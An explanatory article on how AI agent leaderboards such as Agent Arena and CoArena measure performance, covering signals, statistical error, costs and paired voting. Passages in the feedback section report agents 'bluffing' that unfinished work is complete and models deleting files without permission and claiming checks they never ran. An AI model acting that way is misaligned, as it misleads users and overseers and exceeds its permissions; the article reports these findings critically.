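A model's score also depends on which other models are on the list. If a third model with an 80% success rate were added to the first example, the baseline would rise from 65% to 70%, and B's score would fall from +5 to 0 even though its success rate had not changed. The gaps between models would stay the same.

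According to Arena (2026), the ranking of August 13 used 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort led with an effect of +12.19%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with +12.01% and Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort with +11.95%. If the sessions were split equally among the models and each gave a yes-or-no result, the difference between two models on one signal would have a standard error of up to 0.37 points. Averaging several signals could lower that error, but sessions with no result for some signals raise it. The top three were only 0.24 points apart, so their order could well be due to chance.

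### The five original signals

Agent Arena started with these signals:

| Signal | What Arena recorded |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
| Praise against complaint | Whether the user's praise outnumbered the complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to get one to work after an error, with a penalty for giving up |
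| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

Arena calculated a separate effect for each of the five signals, then averaged the five effects. File downloads weren't among the signals, although Arena can see them and users downloaded files more than 50,000 times in the week it described.

The average is hard to interpret. A 5-point gain on confirmed success raises a model's overall score by one point, and so does a 5-point gain from inventing fewer tools, though a user may never notice an invented tool if the agent recovers. Bash recovery made up a fifth of the score, yet only 41.1% of sessions ran any Bash commands. Clicks, praise and accepted corrections also overlap, since all three depend on whether the user is pleased. A buyer who cares mainly about finished work would do better to look at the signals separately.

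Arena also has a stake in how its ranking combines them, because it promotes its own product using a ranking whose rules it writes. In October 2026 it advertised a new version of Max, its service for choosing a model for each request, by citing Max's performance on Agent Arena and a 37% cost saving over top models.

### Mistakes that earned credit

Random assignment balances the tasks that models receive, but not what happens afterwards. Two of the original signals used only sessions in which something had gone wrong, and how often that happens depends on the model.

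Suppose a weak agent makes 100 mistakes, 80 easy to fix and 20 hard. After the user points them out, it fixes all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, so its steerability is 80%. A better agent avoids the easy mistakes, makes the same 20 hard ones and fixes five. Its steerability is only 25%, even though it leaves fewer mistakes unfixed (15 rather than 20).

On September 30, Arena acknowledged this fault and changed the signal to cover every turn it can judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections still count against a model more than a single correction it resolves at once.

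Bash recovery had the same fault, since a model that made no errors got no credit for avoiding them. The old rules also wrongly counted some empty searches as failures, and they counted any later successful command as a recovery, even an unrelated one. On October 12, Arena replaced the signal with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command and uses a language model to decide what counts as a failure.

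The new measure also has a weakness, because trivial commands lower the failure rate. An agent with 5 failures in 50 commands has a failure rate of 10%, but if it also runs 50 commands that cannot fail, its rate falls to 5%. Using a language model as the judge may introduce another bias. In September, Arena reported that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. The bias is probably smaller here, because deciding whether a command failed depends less on taste than comparing two answers does.

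### The November index and the cost of a task

On November 18, 2026, Arena revised the signals again and introduced the Agent Arena Index, which gives scores in points instead of percentages. Separate indexes cover coding, other knowledge work and chat. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated November 22, ranks 69 models from 1,064,228 sessions and shows four signals: task completion, praise against complaint, steerability and Bash Reliability. It no longer includes a signal for invented tools. The scores still come from randomly assigned sessions, and Arena lists the median cost of a task beside them but doesn't count it in the index.

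| Model and reasoning effort | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), preliminary | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |
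| GPT-6.1 Terra (Max) | 1,275 | 1,237 | $1.65 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but on task completion it is 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs about a quarter as much. Fable's lead must therefore come from the other three signals. That lead may be worth the higher price if a person works alongside the agent all day, but less so if the agent works unattended. The index's points resemble ratings from the vote-based arena, where a 107-point lead would mean winning about 65% of comparisons. The same lead on the index doesn't necessarily mean that, because the index combines signals instead of counting votes between two agents.

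Random assignment also makes costs easier to compare, since no model gets an unusual share of long jobs. Arena found that some models with low list prices cost more in practice, either because they took more steps or because users needed more turns to get what they wanted. Extra steps and turns both use more tokens, so they would raise a model's place in a token ranking such as OpenRouter's.

The median can still mislead someone planning a budget. An agent that spends $1 on 60% of its tasks and $50 on the rest has a median cost of $1 and an average cost of $20.60, and the bill depends on the average.

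### Who clicks, and what they approve

People who use Agent Mode let a website choose the model and handle their files. Companies with confidential code are probably less willing to do this than students and hobbyists. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the people who use Agent Mode, but their work may differ from a company's. Separate scores for coding and other work help buyers if the tasks in each category are similar to their own.

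Feedback is a bigger problem, because a model can influence who gives it. If the user clicks neither button, the task presumably has no confirmed outcome. Suppose two equally good agents each receive 1,000 tasks and solve 600. Agent D's users click a button after one task in five, whatever the result. Agent E describes its failed tasks so confidently that users click "disapprove" after only one in ten of them.

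| | Approvals | Disapprovals | Confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 120 of 600 successes | 80 of 400 failures | 60% |
| E | 120 of 600 successes | 40 of 400 failures | 75% |

E leads by 15 points without solving any more tasks, and more sessions wouldn't correct this. To measure such effects, Arena could ask a random sample of users for a verdict on every task and compare their answers with the voluntary clicks.

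Users can also approve work that isn't finished. Arena found that on requests with several parts, agents covered every part 58% of the time, left a part incomplete 34% of the time, and silently dropped a part 8% of the time. Arena calls presenting incomplete work as complete "bluffing". In the launch discussion on Product Hunt's *Agent Mode on Arena*, Arena staff wrote that agents are more likely to wrongly report that they have finished on complex tasks, which are also the hardest for users to check.

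If one agent bluffs on 12% of tasks and another on 4%, and users miss half of the bluffs, the agent that bluffs more gains 4 points of undeserved approval over the other. That adds 0.8 points to an average of five signals, more than three times the gap between first and third place in August.

In October, Arena published an Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims that work is finished. Arena reported that even leading models had deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. Because this index is separate from the coding ranking, a model can rank high for coding while misleading its users more often than a lower-ranked one.

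### One harness for every model

Agent Arena so far randomises only the main model, the one that decides which tools to call. All the models run in Arena's own harness, so their ranking may differ for a programmer who uses Claude Code or Codex.

Costs are especially unlikely to carry over. Arena tested 21 combinations of models with three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) and found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

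Arena's harness also changes over time. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that agents gained connections to GitHub on August 26 and to Gmail, Google Drive and other services on October 27. These additions change what agents can do and what users ask for, so a model's scores from July and November may not be comparable.

Arena plans to randomise tools, instructions and harnesses too. The formula allows for this by multiplying together one weight for each component. The result would be each model's average effect across the harnesses in the mix. This is fairer than relying on a single harness, but it can still mislead, because a model that gains 10 points in one harness and loses 10 in another would look average even though no user would see average results. Measuring every pairing of model and harness would need much more data. Three harnesses and 69 models would make 207 pairings,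 each with a third of the sessions that a model has now.

### CoArena's paired runs

Agent Arena relies on large numbers to even out differences between the tasks its agents receive. CoArena (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), an arena for agents that operate a desktop or a web browser, instead gives each user's task to two agents. Both start at the same time on identical virtual computers, with the same tools, step limit and time limit. A judge, who may be the user, then watches replays of both runs and inspects the results without knowing which agents produced them. The judge can choose either agent, declare a tie, reject both or abstain.

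The system pairs agents at random but is more likely to pick those with few comparisons. An agent's weight in the draw is 1/√(n + 4), where n is its number of comparisons, so an agent with none has five times the weight of an agent with 96. The system also favours opponents of similar strength, since even matches are more informative.

CoArena turns the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It leaves out comparisons in which the text named a model, an outage stopped one of the agents, or the judge voted faster than anyone could have read the results. If someone other than the user has judged a comparison, the user's vote doesn't count.

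### Thirty comparisons and a range of ranks

An agent with fewer than 30 comparisons appears on CoArena's list without a rank or a fitted rating. One reason is that the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best estimate for an agent that has won all its comparisons, since a higher rating always fits the record better. CoArena adds a small penalty that keeps the rating finite, but the rating then depends more on the penalty than on the agent.

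Thirty comparisons are still very few. Even against well-matched opponents, they leave a 95% margin of about 124 points either way, and a 124-point lead means winning 67% of comparisons. CoArena therefore gives each agent it ranks a range of places instead of a single place. To calculate the ranges, it draws each agent's rating 2,000 times from a bell curve around its estimate, ranks the agents each time, and drops the top and bottom 2.5% of each agent's places.

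Kovuru and Jannu illustrate this with five invented agents and 211 invented votes.

| Agent | Comparisons | Rating (95% interval) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 1140 (1073 to 1206) | 1 to 2 |
| B | 87 | 1050 (988 to 1111) | 1 to 3 |
| C | 87 | 992 (931 to 1053) | 2 to 4 |
| D | 82 | 941 (877 to 1005) | 3 to 5 |
| E | 80 | 877 (809 to 945) | 4 to 5 |

Agent A came first in 97.3% of the draws. Its range of ranks still includes second place because the remaining 2.7% is slightly more than the method cuts off. Agent Arena is less strict with new entries. It labelled Gemini 4 Neon "preliminary" in November but still ranked it fourth for coding.

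The intervals also depend on how many people voted. Votes from the same judge may reflect that judge's tastes, so CoArena treats them as one cluster when it calculates errors. If three people had cast all 211 votes, CoArena would have published no intervals, because the method needs more judges than agents. Kovuru and Jannu warn that in a new arena a few people cast most of the votes, and that many comparisons are judged only by the user who submitted the task.

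CoArena refits its ratings every 30 seconds, but its intervals don't allow for readers who keep checking the list.

### What paired votes have found so far

All the figures in the CoArena paper are simulated, invented for illustration or calculated from stated assumptions. None come from real agents, so the paper supports the design but not any claim about which agent is best. The founders also have a commercial interest, since their company sells a computer-use agent and builds training environments for AI labs, according to Y Combinator's *Coasty*. Blind voting would keep judges from favouring the company's own agent if it entered, but the founders would still set the step limits and the tools.

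An earlier arena with a similar design does have results. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 high-quality votes on 12 agents and found that users' preferences differed substantially from the results of fixed benchmarks. Paper Notes' *Computer Agent Arena*, a summary of the study, gives these figures for the top three:

| Agent | Rating | Votes | Tasks judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
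| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4's 75-point rating lead over UI-TARS-1.5 means that users would prefer it in about 61% of direct comparisons, yet its share of correct tasks was only 2.1 percentage points higher. With about 500 votes for each agent, the rating gap is roughly three standard errors, while the gap in correctness could easily be due to chance. Users may have preferred the way Claude worked or presented its results. A rating from paired votes can't separate that preference from correct work unless judges also record whether each agent succeeded, as they did here.

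CoArena treats a single model and a team of models as the same kind of entrant, so its ratings don't show whether a good result came from the model, the harness or extra computing within each step. The ratings also don't show how often an agent succeeds. CoArena counts a tie when a judge rejects both runs, so two agents that fail nine tasks in ten can have the same ratings as two that succeed at nine in ten. CoArena labels these rejections separately, and publishing how often they occur for each agent beside its rating would let readers tell the two cases apart.
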